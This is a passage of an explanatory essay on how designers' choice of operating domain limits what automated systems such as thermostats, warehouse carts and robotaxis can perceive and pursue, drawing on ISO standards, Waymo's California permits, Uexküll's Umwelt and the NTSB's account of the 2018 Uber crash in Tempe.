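# How the operating domain chosen by designers limits what automated systems can perceive and pursue

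## What an operating domain is and who sets it

An operating domain is the part of the world that designers built a system to deal with, together with the goals they built it to reach there. A lift's domain is a shaft, a number of floors and the buttons people have pressed. A driverless taxi's domain includes roads, weather, other traffic and a map of the streets where the company may carry passengers. Designers have to set a boundary for every automated system because sensors, computing power and engineers' time are limited. Things outside the boundary can still affect the result. Most of the exact vocabulary comes from engineers of automated vehicles, who have gone furthest in writing the boundary down, but the idea also applies to simpler systems such as thermostats.

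### The loop between a system and its surroundings

An automated system works in a loop with its surroundings. It receives some information about the world, called the observation, through sensors or, for software, through an input such as a typed request. It uses the observation to compute an action, which changes the world a little and so changes the next observation. The state is the full condition of the surroundings at a given moment, whether or not any sensor detects it. The objective is the quantity or criterion by which the system ranks outcomes and chooses actions. The same parts appear in the OECD's *What is AI?*, which explains the definition of an AI system that OECD member countries revised in 2023. Under that definition, a machine-based system takes input and, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers how to generate outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

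A household thermostat is about the simplest complete example. A sensor in the hallway measures the air temperature. If the set point is 20 °C, a switch might turn the boiler on when the reading falls to 19.5 °C and off when it rises to 20.5 °C. The state of the house also includes damp in the bathroom, an open bedroom window, the price of gas and whether anyone is at home, but the thermostat's only observation is the temperature reading. An open window affects the thermostat only by lowering that reading, so it responds with more heat, as it would on a cold night.

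The thermostat's designer has therefore fixed an environment (one temperature reading, at one spot on one wall) and a goal (one set point). The occupant can change the set point to 18 or 23, but only along the scale the designer provided, and cannot set a target for the gas bill or the dampness of the bathroom.

To illustrate most questions about operating domains, an example system must be able to move and do damage. A hypothetical but ordinary example is a driverless cart that carries boxes around a warehouse. Its software holds three variables: the cart's position on a floor plan, its battery charge, and its distance to nearby obstacles. The cart can speed up, slow down, turn, stop and go to a charging point. Its owners score it on deliveries per hour, and the software picks the routes and speeds that raise the score.

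The cart has no variable for a wet floor. If a pipe leaks in an aisle, the wheels grip less and the cart travels further under the same braking, but until it brakes, its three readings are the same as they would be on a dry floor. The water is an excluded factor, meaning that it affects the outcome but is not one of the system's variables.

Deliveries per hour is an explicit objective, a number that a developer writes into the software. The OECD explanation also covers objectives that nobody writes down. A driving program with the rule "if the traffic light is red, stop" serves the goal of avoiding accidents, although that goal appears nowhere in its code. A language model that learns to imitate human text acquires whatever objectives are implicit in the text, and its engineers may not know what those are. A recommender system may narrow down what its users want only by interacting with them.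 The OECD traces all of these objectives back to a human who started the development. People set the language model's objectives less directly than those of the cart and the thermostat, for which somebody chose the number.

### The operational design domain

Vehicle engineers' standard term for the environmental half of an operating domain is the operational design domain, or ODD. The definition in general use comes from a 2021 document by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an engineers' association. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated transport, reproduces it. An ODD is the set of operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving automation system, or one feature of it. These include limits of weather, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features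 that must be present or absent.

*Road Vehicles* (2023), the standard numbered ISO 34503, specifies how to describe an operational design domain (ODD). It applies mainly to systems at levels 3 and 4 of the industry's automation scale, which do all the driving but only under stated conditions. A level 5 system would drive anywhere, so its ODD is unlimited. The standard sorts the conditions into scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery elements stay in one place and include zones, junctions, tunnels, and the drivable surface with its lanes, signs and edges. A bridge that opens for ships counts as scenery because it stays in the same location even when it opens. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are other road users and the vehicle itself.

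The entries under each heading are divided into more specific ones, and ISO wants them to be measurable. If a system can handle only light rain, its ODD should specify rainfall of less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Conditions may depend on one another, so a car might have a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. They may also depend on duration, so a manufacturer could set the boundary at two minutes of heavy rain.

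Two of ISO's rules cover what an operating domain definition leaves unmentioned. A definition that names a broad category includes all of its predefined subcategories, and one that names a zone includes everything inside it unless the author explicitly excludes something. An author who overlooks a hazard therefore declares the system fit to handle it.

An ODD is a list of conditions, and none of the three headings covers the purpose of a trip or the criterion the software uses to choose between manoeuvres. These goals are set elsewhere, usually in code and company policy, and no comparable public document records them.

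The cart's missing variable appears in a British specification for automated driving, which the ISO standard drew on. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) lists "wet road" and "standing water" among the conditions of a driving surface, along with ice, flooding, snow, mirages and contamination by leaves, oil, mud or rocks. The British Standards Institution (BSI) has since replaced that edition with one it describes as guidance on applying the ISO standard (BSI, 2025). The 2020 edition includes a worked example, the ODD of an off-road trial by the Capri project in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, which is a useful contrast to a commercial filing.

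Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), a commercial filing, sets out where and when the company's robotaxis may carry passengers in California.

| Condition | Waymo in California | Capri trial, as given by Khastgir |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | All types, from freeways to driveways, inside a mapped area | Shared space only, no public roads |
| Rain | All rain | Up to 10 mm an hour |
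| Snow and ice | No driverless operation with widespread accumulation on the road | Light and moderate snowfall, small depths on the ground, no ice |
| Wind | No separate entry | Up to 15 metres a second |
| Standing water | No separate entry | Small depths only |
| Light | Day and night | Day and night |

Waymo's operating domain is much wider than Capri's and much less detailed. Apart from the map, its only firm exclusion is for snow and ice. The Capri example is inconsistent. Khastgir gives it as both a checklist and a text. The checklist allows standing water in "small depths only", but the text omits that limit. Someone who built or tested from the text would have had a larger domain than someone who used the checklist.

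### Who draws the boundary

ISO leaves the developer to define the operational design domain (ODD) and the manufacturer to decide exactly where its boundary lies. Before deployment, the developer should compare the ODD with what other interested parties require. A city council may also write its own ODD, for instance in a tender for a shuttle service.

*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), a decision by staff of California's Public Utilities Commission, describes how the state approves an ODD. The manufacturer names the ODD in its application to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which reviews it and issues a permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. To enlarge the area, the manufacturer must apply again and wait. Waymo's legal domain therefore grew by permit, regardless of what its software learned in the meantime. It took in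 San Francisco and part of San Mateo County in late 2022, parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and further stretches of northern and southern California in November 2025. Waymo can also shrink the domain from day to day, since the filing reserves the company's right to restrict its cars at certain hours, in certain weather or around certain road features.

The people who live in the new territory have less say. San Diego's transit agency protested the latest expansion because it feared that stopped cars would block its buses and trolley tracks, and it cited a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. It also argued that cities should have a say in whether the service comes to them. Huneycutt recorded the objections but set them aside because the review covered only the passenger safety plan. The DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road, and local control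 belonged in a separate rulemaking.

A regulator can also narrow an operating domain. Freeways come first on Waymo's list of roads, but the California DMV barred its cars from them on 11 November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the construction incidents involved no collisions or injuries. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the DMV imposed the ban by adding a restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, and that Waymo then took its cars off freeways in its other markets.

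The filing doesn't mention road works, although Khastgir lists them in the taxonomy. Under ISO's rule for conditions left unmentioned, the word "freeways" includes them. A car may fail in a work zone because its software has no category for the closure, or because it has the category but handles the closure badly, and the DMV could act without determining which.

Outside road traffic, the nearest legal counterpart to an operating domain is the "intended purpose" in the EU AI Act. This is the use a provider intends for an AI system, including the context and conditions given in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

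### Three domains that can come apart

The word "domain" has several meanings that are easily confused. ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions in which an automated driving system will be expected to operate once deployed. While the ODD specifies a system, the target operational domain describes a place where systems from different makers may all have to operate. BSI (2023) uses slightly wider wording, the real-world conditions that a system may experience during deployment, and notes that some of them may lie outside the ODD. Usage has not settled, and FAME lists "target operational domain" as a synonym for ODD.

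ISO is inconsistent about how the two relate. It says in one clause that the target domain is often a superset of the ODD, and a few lines later that the ODD is in general a superset of the target domain. The first statement most likely describes what tends to happen, and the second what a buyer should demand. ISO is clear, however, that in all practical cases an ODD will fail to cover everything that occurs in the target domain, so the vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD.

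Even a target domain is a description that people write beforehand, and neither of ISO's terms refers to the contents of the software. For systems in general, it helps to distinguish three things. The declared domain is the set of conditions that the designers state in writing. The represented domain is the set of variables, categories and actions inside the system. The deployment environment is the actual surroundings in which the system works.

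Suppose the cart's manual permits use on "level indoor floors". The declared domain then includes wet indoor floors, but the software cannot represent water. Conversely, if the safety manager closes an aisle to carts but the software's floor plan still shows it, the aisle is in the represented domain but outside the declared one. Different people usually write the manual and the code, at different times and for different readers, and nothing forces the two to agree.

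The represented domain differs from the deployment environment wherever the environment contains something the software cannot encode. A designer may reasonably leave smoke out of a vehicle's variables because its sensors work well in smoke. But an omission can also be fatal. In 2018, an Uber test car whose software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona.

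A declared domain can fail to match the deployment environment even when it includes the right condition and sets a numerical limit for it. Khastgir points out that rainfall varies within seconds and over tens of metres. A limit of 10 millimetres an hour therefore means little without a stated period and area over which to average, and a vehicle may meet much heavier rain where it is driving even when the average is within the limit.

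Engineers rely on monitoring to handle such departures. The system compares the conditions around it, which ISO calls the current operational domain, with its ODD. If it is about to leave the ODD, it hands over to a person, switches to a reduced mode or stops safely. Waymo's filing contains the same provision. The comparison requires a measured value and a stated limit, and the cart has neither for water on the warehouse floor.

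### Whether a domain belongs to the world or to the system

Engineers disagree about whether an operational design domain (ODD) is a description of places and weather. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, argues that it is a property of one particular system and changes whenever a designer swaps a sensor or alters the software. On this view, ISO has mislabelled its own standard as a taxonomy of ODDs. A catalogue of road types and rain intensities that serves every manufacturer is instead a taxonomy of the operational domain, the wider space of which each system's ODD is a part.

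Shakeri makes the relation exact with a small model. Describe the surroundings by a list of attributes, each with its set of possible values D₁, D₂ and so on. The operational domain is then every combination of values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

An ODD specification is a list of statements about attributes of the operational domain, and the ODD is the part of that domain where all the statements are true. If the only attributes are road type (motorway, regional or rural) and whether a pedestrian is present, there are six possible combinations. The specification "on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited" allows only one of them. Adding a speed limit of 60 km/h makes the ODD an infinite set, because speed is continuous, but the specification still has only three statements. Engineers often confuse the ODD with its specification, and this difference in size is a good reason to keep them separate.

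A vehicle may have no detector for some attribute, and its specification may not mention it. Shakeri proposes a "permissive assumption" as the basic convention, under which the system permits all values of any attribute the specification leaves out. For example, a cart whose specification never mentions water is permitted to drive through any amount of it. Shakeri notes that stricter conventions are possible.

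The dispute is less substantive than its tone suggests, because ISO also states that an ODD specifies a system and leaves the description of places to the target operational domain. But ISO lets a city council write an ODD for a service it has not yet bought. At that point the ODD does not belong to any system, so it is a requirement. Shakeri's complaint is fair there, and it matters in practice because a reader who mistakes a requirement for a capability will believe that the vehicle has been tested in conditions that the council only wants it to handle.

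Shakeri's own operational domain, however, is also a selection from the world, since somebody chooses every list of attributes with some activity in mind. He grants that the choice depends on how much detail the system's operation needs, so one standard may include the type of asphalt while another leaves it out as too fine a detail.

The computer scientists Agre and Horswill made the general point in *Lifeworld Analysis*, long before the vehicle standards existed. They start from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's early AI work on problem solving. On their reading, the world appears in that work only through "the differences that make a difference for this agent", given its representations, actions and goals. Two agents with different senses and abilities therefore inhabit different task environments, even if they stand in the same room and want the same thing. Agre and Horswill keep this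 way of describing an environment but reject the assumption that agents must reason by searching through a space of possible moves. They also bring in custom, defining a "lifeworld" as an environment described in terms of the activities that habitually go on there. Cats and people who share a house live in different lifeworlds, because a ball of yarn or the space under a chair means something different to each, and a kitchen is a different lifeworld for a chef than for a mechanic.

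The warehouse is likewise one building but several environments. The person who mops the floor notices whether it is wet or greasy, while the cart represents it only as a plan with obstacles. That difference is usually harmless, and Agre and Horswill's account of hospitals helps explain why. Nobody can see whether a surface is sterile, so hospitals rely on fixed routines to keep things sterile. Staff wash, wear masks and gloves, and disinfect surfaces on a schedule whether or not the surfaces need it, and they treat a tongue depressor as clean if it is still in its paper wrapper.

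Warehouses do the same for the cart. A roof keeps the rain out and a cleaner deals with spills, so the cart's designers could leave water out of the software with almost no downside. They relied, perhaps without thinking about it, on other people's work. If the cleaning contract lapses, spills stay on the floor, but the cart's position, battery and obstacle readings don't change.

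## What the system can perceive

If a spill leaves all three of the cart's readings unchanged, better software cannot detect it, at least until the cart brakes. This limit is logical and does not depend on the engineers' skill. Roboticists express it with basic set theory.

### States that share an observation

An observation function maps each state of the world to the observation that a system's sensors produce in that state. Suomalainen, Nilles and LaValle (2019), in *Virtual Reality for Robots*, write it as h: X → Y, where X is the set of states and Y the set of possible observations. Sensors usually map many states to the same observation. Their example is a proximity sensor that returns TRUE within five centimetres of a wall and FALSE otherwise. It returns TRUE at every position that close to any wall in the building, whatever the wall is made of.

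The states that share an observation y form a cell:

h⁻¹(y) = {x in X : h(x) = y}

Every state belongs to exactly one cell, so the cells partition X. Engineers call it aliasing when two states in the same cell require different actions.

For the cart, let a state be (p, b, d, w), where p is its position, b its battery charge, d its distance to the nearest obstacle, and w is 1 on a wet floor and 0 on a dry one. The observation function drops the last entry. Let π be any rule that picks an action from the current observation. The proof takes two lines:

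h(p, b, d, 0) = (p, b, d) = h(p, b, d, 1)

so π(h(p, b, d, 0)) = π(h(p, b, d, 1))

The cart does the same thing on both floors. The proof holds for any kind of rule π, whether it is ten lines of code or an enormous neural network. If the rule chooses at random, it still gives each action the same probability on both floors.

When a system cannot tell two states apart, the harm depends on how much the right actions for them differ. Suppose a delivery cart that cannot tell wet concrete from dry travels at 2 metres a second, and the coefficient of friction μ is 0.5 on dry concrete and 0.2 on wet. Its stopping distance, v²/2μg, is then about 0.4 metres on the dry floor and 1 metre on the wet one. If the cart brakes 0.7 metres from a shelf, it stops in time when the floor is dry but hits the shelf when it is wet. Braking at 1.1 metres is safe on both floors but slows deliveries on every dry day.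 A designer can therefore make a system safe across a set of states it cannot tell apart, but only if the designer knows which states are in the set.

Suomalainen and two colleagues wanted to test robots by feeding artificial input to their sensors, a kind of virtual reality for machines. A complete illusion is feasible for a robot but practically impossible for a person, because it would have to include details such as the temperature of the room and the pressure of the floor under the feet. The robot's fake world can also be crude. If its software uses a range finder only to check whether an obstacle is within some threshold, the fake input has to get only that fact right. This also makes it easier to deceive a delivery robot, and the researchers list such attacks among the things their method could be used to study.

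Cells also give a way to compare sensors. According to *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022), if one sensor's cells subdivide another's, the finer sensor can simulate the coarser one. A thermometer can stand in for a frost alarm, for example, but not the reverse. A camera and a radar usually can't replace each other because each distinguishes some states that the other doesn't, which is a good reason to fit both.

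Designers also choose to treat some distinct sensor readings as the same. *Toward a language-theoretic foundation for planning and filtering* (2018) gives the example of an iRobot Create, which is based on a robot vacuum cleaner and has to follow a wall on its left without driving off a drop. Ideal versions of its five range sensors would produce five real numbers. Successive steps clip these numbers to the range the real sensors support, use thresholds to convert them into a few symbols, and combine the symbols into a single bit. The designers left the discarded detail out of the represented domain because they decided the task did not need it, so a better sensor would not restore it.

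### Memory and probing

The two-line proof covers only rules that act on the current observation. A system with memory can act on its history, so it may be able to distinguish two states that look the same now if they looked different a moment ago or will look different after the next action.

*Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) gives the basic method for using a history. The system starts with the set of all states it could be in. After each action, it works out which states could follow from each member of the set, keeps those that are compatible with the new observation, and discards the rest. If ι is the old set, u the action and y the observation, then

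new ι = the union, over all x in ι, of F(x, u, y)

where F(x, u, y) contains the states that can follow x under u and that fit y.

The cart starts with two possibilities, a dry floor and a wet one. It brakes from 2 metres a second, and its position readings show that it took a metre to stop. That distance rules out a dry floor, so braking has split the cell. Designers could program the cart to brake gently at the entrance to each aisle. This test takes time, which lowers the score for deliveries per hour, and it has to come early, because a cart that first brakes 0.7 metres from a shelf on a wet floor will hit the shelf before it can detect the problem. The designers must also have included wetness in their list of possible states, since the update can only remove states from the set.

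Evidence is seldom so clean, and many systems keep probabilities instead of just a set of possible states. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) defines the information state as the cell that the sensors report and a probability distribution over the states inside it. If a cell contains only one state, the observation reveals that state. Otherwise the distribution represents the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the warehouse floor is wet 2 per cent of the time, and long stops follow 90 per cent of brakings on a wet floor but also 5 per cent on a dry one, because some carts have worn tyres. After one long stop, the probability of a wet floor is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27 per cent. A second long stop would raise it to about 87 per cent if the two were independent, but they aren't, because tyres that were worn at the first stop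 are still worn at the second.

How much a system must remember depends on its task. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (2023) considers robots that must determine whether they have reached a goal when no sensor reports it directly. Suppose the cart has to visit two loading bays in either order. If it stores only "finished" or "not finished", it cannot tell on reaching bay B whether it has already been to bay A. It has to store which bays it has visited, a finer distinction than whether it has finished.

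Memory cannot help a system distinguish between two states that always lead to the same observations, whatever the system does. For example, a household thermostat cannot determine the price of gas from its temperature readings and boiler switching, however many of them it records.

### Signals, categories and expectations

A fact about the world can get lost at several points between the sensor and the action.

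Sometimes the system gets no signal of a condition, as when the floor is wet and the cart has not yet braked. Another sensor or a deliberate test can provide that signal.

Sometimes a system receives a signal but has no category for it. Suppose the owners fit the cart with a camera, and its software labels everything in the picture as shelf, person, cart or floor. A puddle now changes the pixels, but the software can only label it "floor". The camera is good enough, but the cart lacks a fifth category and examples to learn it from.

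The software may also have the right category but be built on a wrong assumption about it. If an engineer adds "liquid" to the list but assumes that tyres grip a wet floor as well as a dry one, the cart will label a spill correctly and still brake too late.

All of these carts look the same to a bystander because none of them slows down. An investigator needs the internal logs to find out which fault occurred and whether a new sensor would have helped. It would not have helped the cart that already had a camera.

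### The tick's world and the programmer's

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) described animals in similar terms long before anyone wrote observation functions for robots. His best-known example is the tick, which Ziemke and Sharkey (2001) retell in *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals*. The tick hangs motionless on a branch until butyric acid from a passing mammal's skin glands makes it drop. The touch of hair then makes it move about until it finds skin, and the warmth of the skin makes it bore in and drink.

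Uexküll called the world an animal perceives its Merkwelt and the world it acts on its Wirkwelt. Together they make up its Umwelt. Of the hundreds of stimuli that come from a mammal's body, only three are part of the tick's Umwelt. The tick's cells, in the sense used above, are huge. Soma and Herstad add in *Turning Away from an Anthropocentric View on Robotics* that the tick has no sense of taste and will drink any liquid of the right temperature.

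Uexküll thought the poverty of the tick's world was an advantage because it made the tick's actions certain. For the tick, he wrote, "security is more important than wealth." Engineers who reduce five range readings to one bit similarly trade detail for certainty. This works as long as the remaining cues reliably accompany what the system needs to detect. In the woods, the smell of butyric acid and a warm surface nearly always come from a mammal, but an experimenter can easily provide both without one.

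The roboticist Rodney Brooks brought the word Merkwelt into AI in the 1980s and used it to criticise his own field. According to Ziemke and Sharkey, who believe he was the first AI researcher to draw directly on Uexküll, Brooks objected that AI programs of the time contained descriptions of the world that programmers had found by examining their own thinking. A program might describe a chair as something to sit or stand on, which is useful to a person but not to a wheeled robot, which can do neither. Brooks argued that each kind of robot has its own sensors and therefore its own Merkwelt, but that programmers were giving their machines a human one.

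People can easily overestimate what a program perceives because its symbols look meaningful. The designer applies the concept of a chair both to real chairs and to a symbol in the program, and anyone who reads the code makes the same connection. But only people connect the symbol to chairs, so the program may have symbols for many things it cannot perceive.

Brooks's alternative was to build robots from simple modules, each linking some sensors to some motors. To make a robot approach a light without hitting anything, a designer might write one module that drives forward, another that overrides it to turn away from obstacles, and a third that turns towards the light. No module contains a description of a room. Ziemke and Sharkey point out that although this removes the human categories, a designer still decides in advance how each sensor reading leads to a movement.

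Later researchers tried to automate that decision too. In an experiment that Ziemke and Sharkey describe, Husbands and colleagues used artificial evolution to develop controllers for a robot that had to approach a white paper triangle on a wall and avoid rectangles. The process also selected which parts of the camera image each controller used. Many of the successful controllers used only two pixels, which were enough to distinguish the triangle from the rectangles in that arena. These controllers would presumably have treated many other things as triangles too, but an observer who saw only the robot's success would be inclined to credit it with a concept of shape. The experiment supports Brooks's claim that a machine's perceptual world need not resemble its designer's. It also shows that a machine that finds its own cues may end up using ones that work only in the place where it found them.

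Soma and Herstad apply the same reasoning to a robotic lawnmower. They argue that whether a chair belongs in a kitchen or a garden is a human distinction, irrelevant to a robot that encounters the chair. A wire around the edge of the lawn keeps the mower out of the flower beds, but the mower treats a tulip that comes up inside the wire as grass. The owners have marked in the garden a distinction that the makers did not build into the mower, much as the warehouse's cleaners made up for the cart's missing variable.

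### Whether a robot has an Umwelt of its own

Soma and Herstad use Uexküll's terms to describe robots but say they don't regard current robots as subjects. Others have asked whether the word "Umwelt" applies to robots literally. Uexküll used it to mean the world an animal experiences as well as the stimuli it responds to.

Emmeche (2001), in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, sets out the case that it does. If an Umwelt requires only the right kind of loop between sensing and acting, then simple machines have one. Around 1950, for example, the physiologist W. Grey Walter built a mechanical tortoise called Elmer, with one photocell, one touch switch and two motors. It explored a room, steered towards moderate light, backed off from bright light, and returned to its lighted hutch to recharge when its battery ran low. By this reasoning, if a tick has an Umwelt, Elmer seems to have one too.

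On the opposing view, the loop produces an experienced world only in something that is already a living subject. Emmeche admits that this looks circular, because it assumes what the argument was supposed to establish. He replies that the demand for a purely behavioural test is itself an assumption, and one that people who study experience have reason to reject. He adds that the argument for Elmer proves too much, because it would also give an experienced world to the spinning governor that regulates a steam engine. The same reasoning would give one to a household thermostat.

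Emmeche argues more persuasively that a robot's lifelike behaviour doesn't justify concluding that it has an Umwelt. People attribute experience to a dog partly by analogy with themselves, and biology supports the analogy because dog and human brains descend from a common ancestral organ. Neither basis is available for a robot. Some robot might still have an Umwelt, and Emmeche allows that this could depend on the device's materials and organisation.

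He also considers a bolder idea, that only a creature that experiences a world can move with the full grace of a higher animal. He concedes that nobody has proved this and that it may be impossible to verify. If a robot did learn to move like a squirrel, one person could say this disproved the idea, and another could say it proved that the robot had experiences.

Ziemke and Sharkey reach a similar conclusion by considering purpose. They grant that learning robots differ from the clocks and engines Uexküll had in mind, because these robots' responses come to depend on their own history. But they point to a robot that follows a male cricket's song, as a female cricket does to find a mate. The robot has no "life-task" that the song could serve, and only the experimenters can count its arrival as a success. A living thing also produces and maintains its own body, whereas a robot starts as a set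 of parts and a program. People choose its task, start the learning and judge the result.

Neither argument affects which states share an observation, and the two-line proof holds for a tick, a cart and a person. But the point about purpose does affect how the boundaries between cells are set. On a Darwinian account, which Uexküll himself rejected, ticks respond to butyric acid because ticks that responded to less useful cues left fewer descendants. A robot's cues depend on what its designers thought relevant, or on a score they chose. A tick that drops at the wrong moment goes hungry, whereas a comparable mistake by a machine may harm someone else.

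### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a modified Volvo with eight radars, eleven cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance by laser. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

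The software first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its recorded positions and a goal that designers had assigned to its class. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane.

Three features of this design mattered that night. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it predicted that they would stay where they were. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only from her measured movement and only while it classified her as a pedestrian.

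It never did so. The NTSB's timeline gives the following classes and predictions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
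| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Radar detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, and the sensors tracked her until the impact. The problem began with how the software categorised her. Each time it changed her category, it also erased her earlier positions, which could have corrected the error. Without them, it could not distinguish walking steadily across the road from standing in it, and it predicted that she was stationary. When a category did last long enough for a history to build up, the prediction was still wrong, because the software assumed that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and she was crossing it.

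The designers' failure to account for jaywalkers therefore only partly explains why the car hit her. The missing goal mattered because the system's classification of her was unstable. A steady "pedestrian" label might have been enough even without the goal. The NTSB writes in one passage that the system failed to classify her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. But its own description of the design connects crosswalks with goals, not classes, and it says elsewhere that identifying objects is hard for any such system.

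At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the object. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to, so they had programmed it to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 miles an hour.

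A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left the car just enough room to stop without emergency braking. The car was then still about 50 metres away. The software treated a situation as an emergency if it called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for a build-up of braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. A rough calculation from those limits gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres from the car's speed of some 44 miles an hour.

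The car was inside its declared domain throughout. Uber allowed testing in the Tempe area only on routes it had already mapped, at up to 45 miles an hour, on urban and rural roads other than highways. It excluded heavy rain, snowfall and accumulated snow, but not darkness. The car was on an approved 11-mile loop, on a dry, lit road, at just under the maximum speed. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. None of Uber's listed limits concerned what pedestrians might do.

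People at Uber knew about jaywalkers. The company trained operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians during tests. Uber had prepared its employees for an event for which its engineers had not given the software an explicit goal, and it relied on the employees to compensate for that gap.

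The NTSB's findings centre on that reliance. The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond.

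The board also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. The company had no safety division or adequate procedures for assessing risk. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the video. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB noted that people are very poor at watching for rare failures in an automated system, and get worse as the system gets more reliable. It also listed two other factors. The woman, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, had crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's transport department had supervised the testing too loosely.

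Volvo had also fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber disabled it during automated driving because the two sets of radars might interfere and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system active, assuming ideal sensors and using 20 variations in how the woman walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

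The software's limits still mattered. Uber put an operator in the car because it expected the software to fail sometimes, and the board found that the company had not adequately managed that risk. But limited perception need not kill anyone if other safeguards compensate for it. In Tempe, Uber had removed or neglected several safeguards that could have compensated.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere, to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake without the one-second delay. It also left Volvo's braking system on and put a second operator back in the car. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and braked in time, though the engineers knew by then which event it had to handle. When the NTSB published its findings, Uber was testing at no more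 than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

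## What the system can pursue

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history, which improved what its cars perceived. It also removed a one-second delay, which changed the trade-off between the risk of a collision and the risk of a false alarm. Designers make trade-offs like this when they set a system's goals. The system can then become very good at adjusting its own behaviour without changing those goals.

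### How a system adapts while its goals stay fixed

Software engineers call a system self-adaptive if it adjusts its own settings to cope with changing conditions, with little or no human help. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) divides such a system into two parts. The managed system does the job users want done. The managing system is a feedback loop that monitors the managed system and its surroundings and adjusts the managed system's settings. People give the managing system its adaptation goals, which are targets for how well the managed system should do its job.

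One example is a wireless network of battery-powered sensors that measure things such as temperature and the presence of people. The sensors pass their readings by radio from one to the next until the data reach a central gateway. Interference, which varies with the weather and other conditions, makes the network lose some data packets. A stronger signal reduces this loss but drains the batteries sooner. The adaptation goals are to keep packet loss below a threshold and to make the batteries last as long as possible. To meet them, the managing system can set the radios to minimum, medium or maximum power.

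Weyns and Andersson measure interference in decibels, from 0 dB in the best conditions to −30 dB in the worst. The network can deliver up to 30 packets a second between 0 and −10 dB, and capacity then falls gradually to 10 packets at −30 dB. They follow the managing system through a series of changes in demand and interference.

| Demand (packets a second) | Interference | Power setting chosen | Battery life |
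|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 dB | Minimum | 5 to 8 years |
| 20 | −5 dB | Medium | 3 to 5 years |
| 15 or 20 | −20 dB | Maximum | 1 to 3 years |
| 5 | −20 dB | Medium | 3 to 5 years |
| 5 | −10 dB | Minimum | 5 to 8 years |

The third row has two figures because Weyns and Andersson give the demand as 15 but call it unchanged from the previous value of 20. The slip makes little difference. If capacity falls in a straight line between the two stated limits, the network can carry exactly 20 packets a second at −20 dB, just enough for the higher figure.

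At each step, the managing system estimates how well each power setting would meet the goals in the current conditions and picks the best one. For example, when demand rises to 20 packets a second, both medium and maximum power would be enough, and it chooses medium because the batteries will last longer. The system's stakeholders decide what counts as best. The network can therefore keep changing its power setting without changing the threshold for packet loss or the preference for long battery life.

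Weyns and Andersson use the term operational design domain (ODD) more broadly than ISO does. ISO's version lists only operating conditions, while theirs also includes the requirements the system has to meet, so it covers both halves of an operating domain. They define the ODD of a system S as a set of working points:

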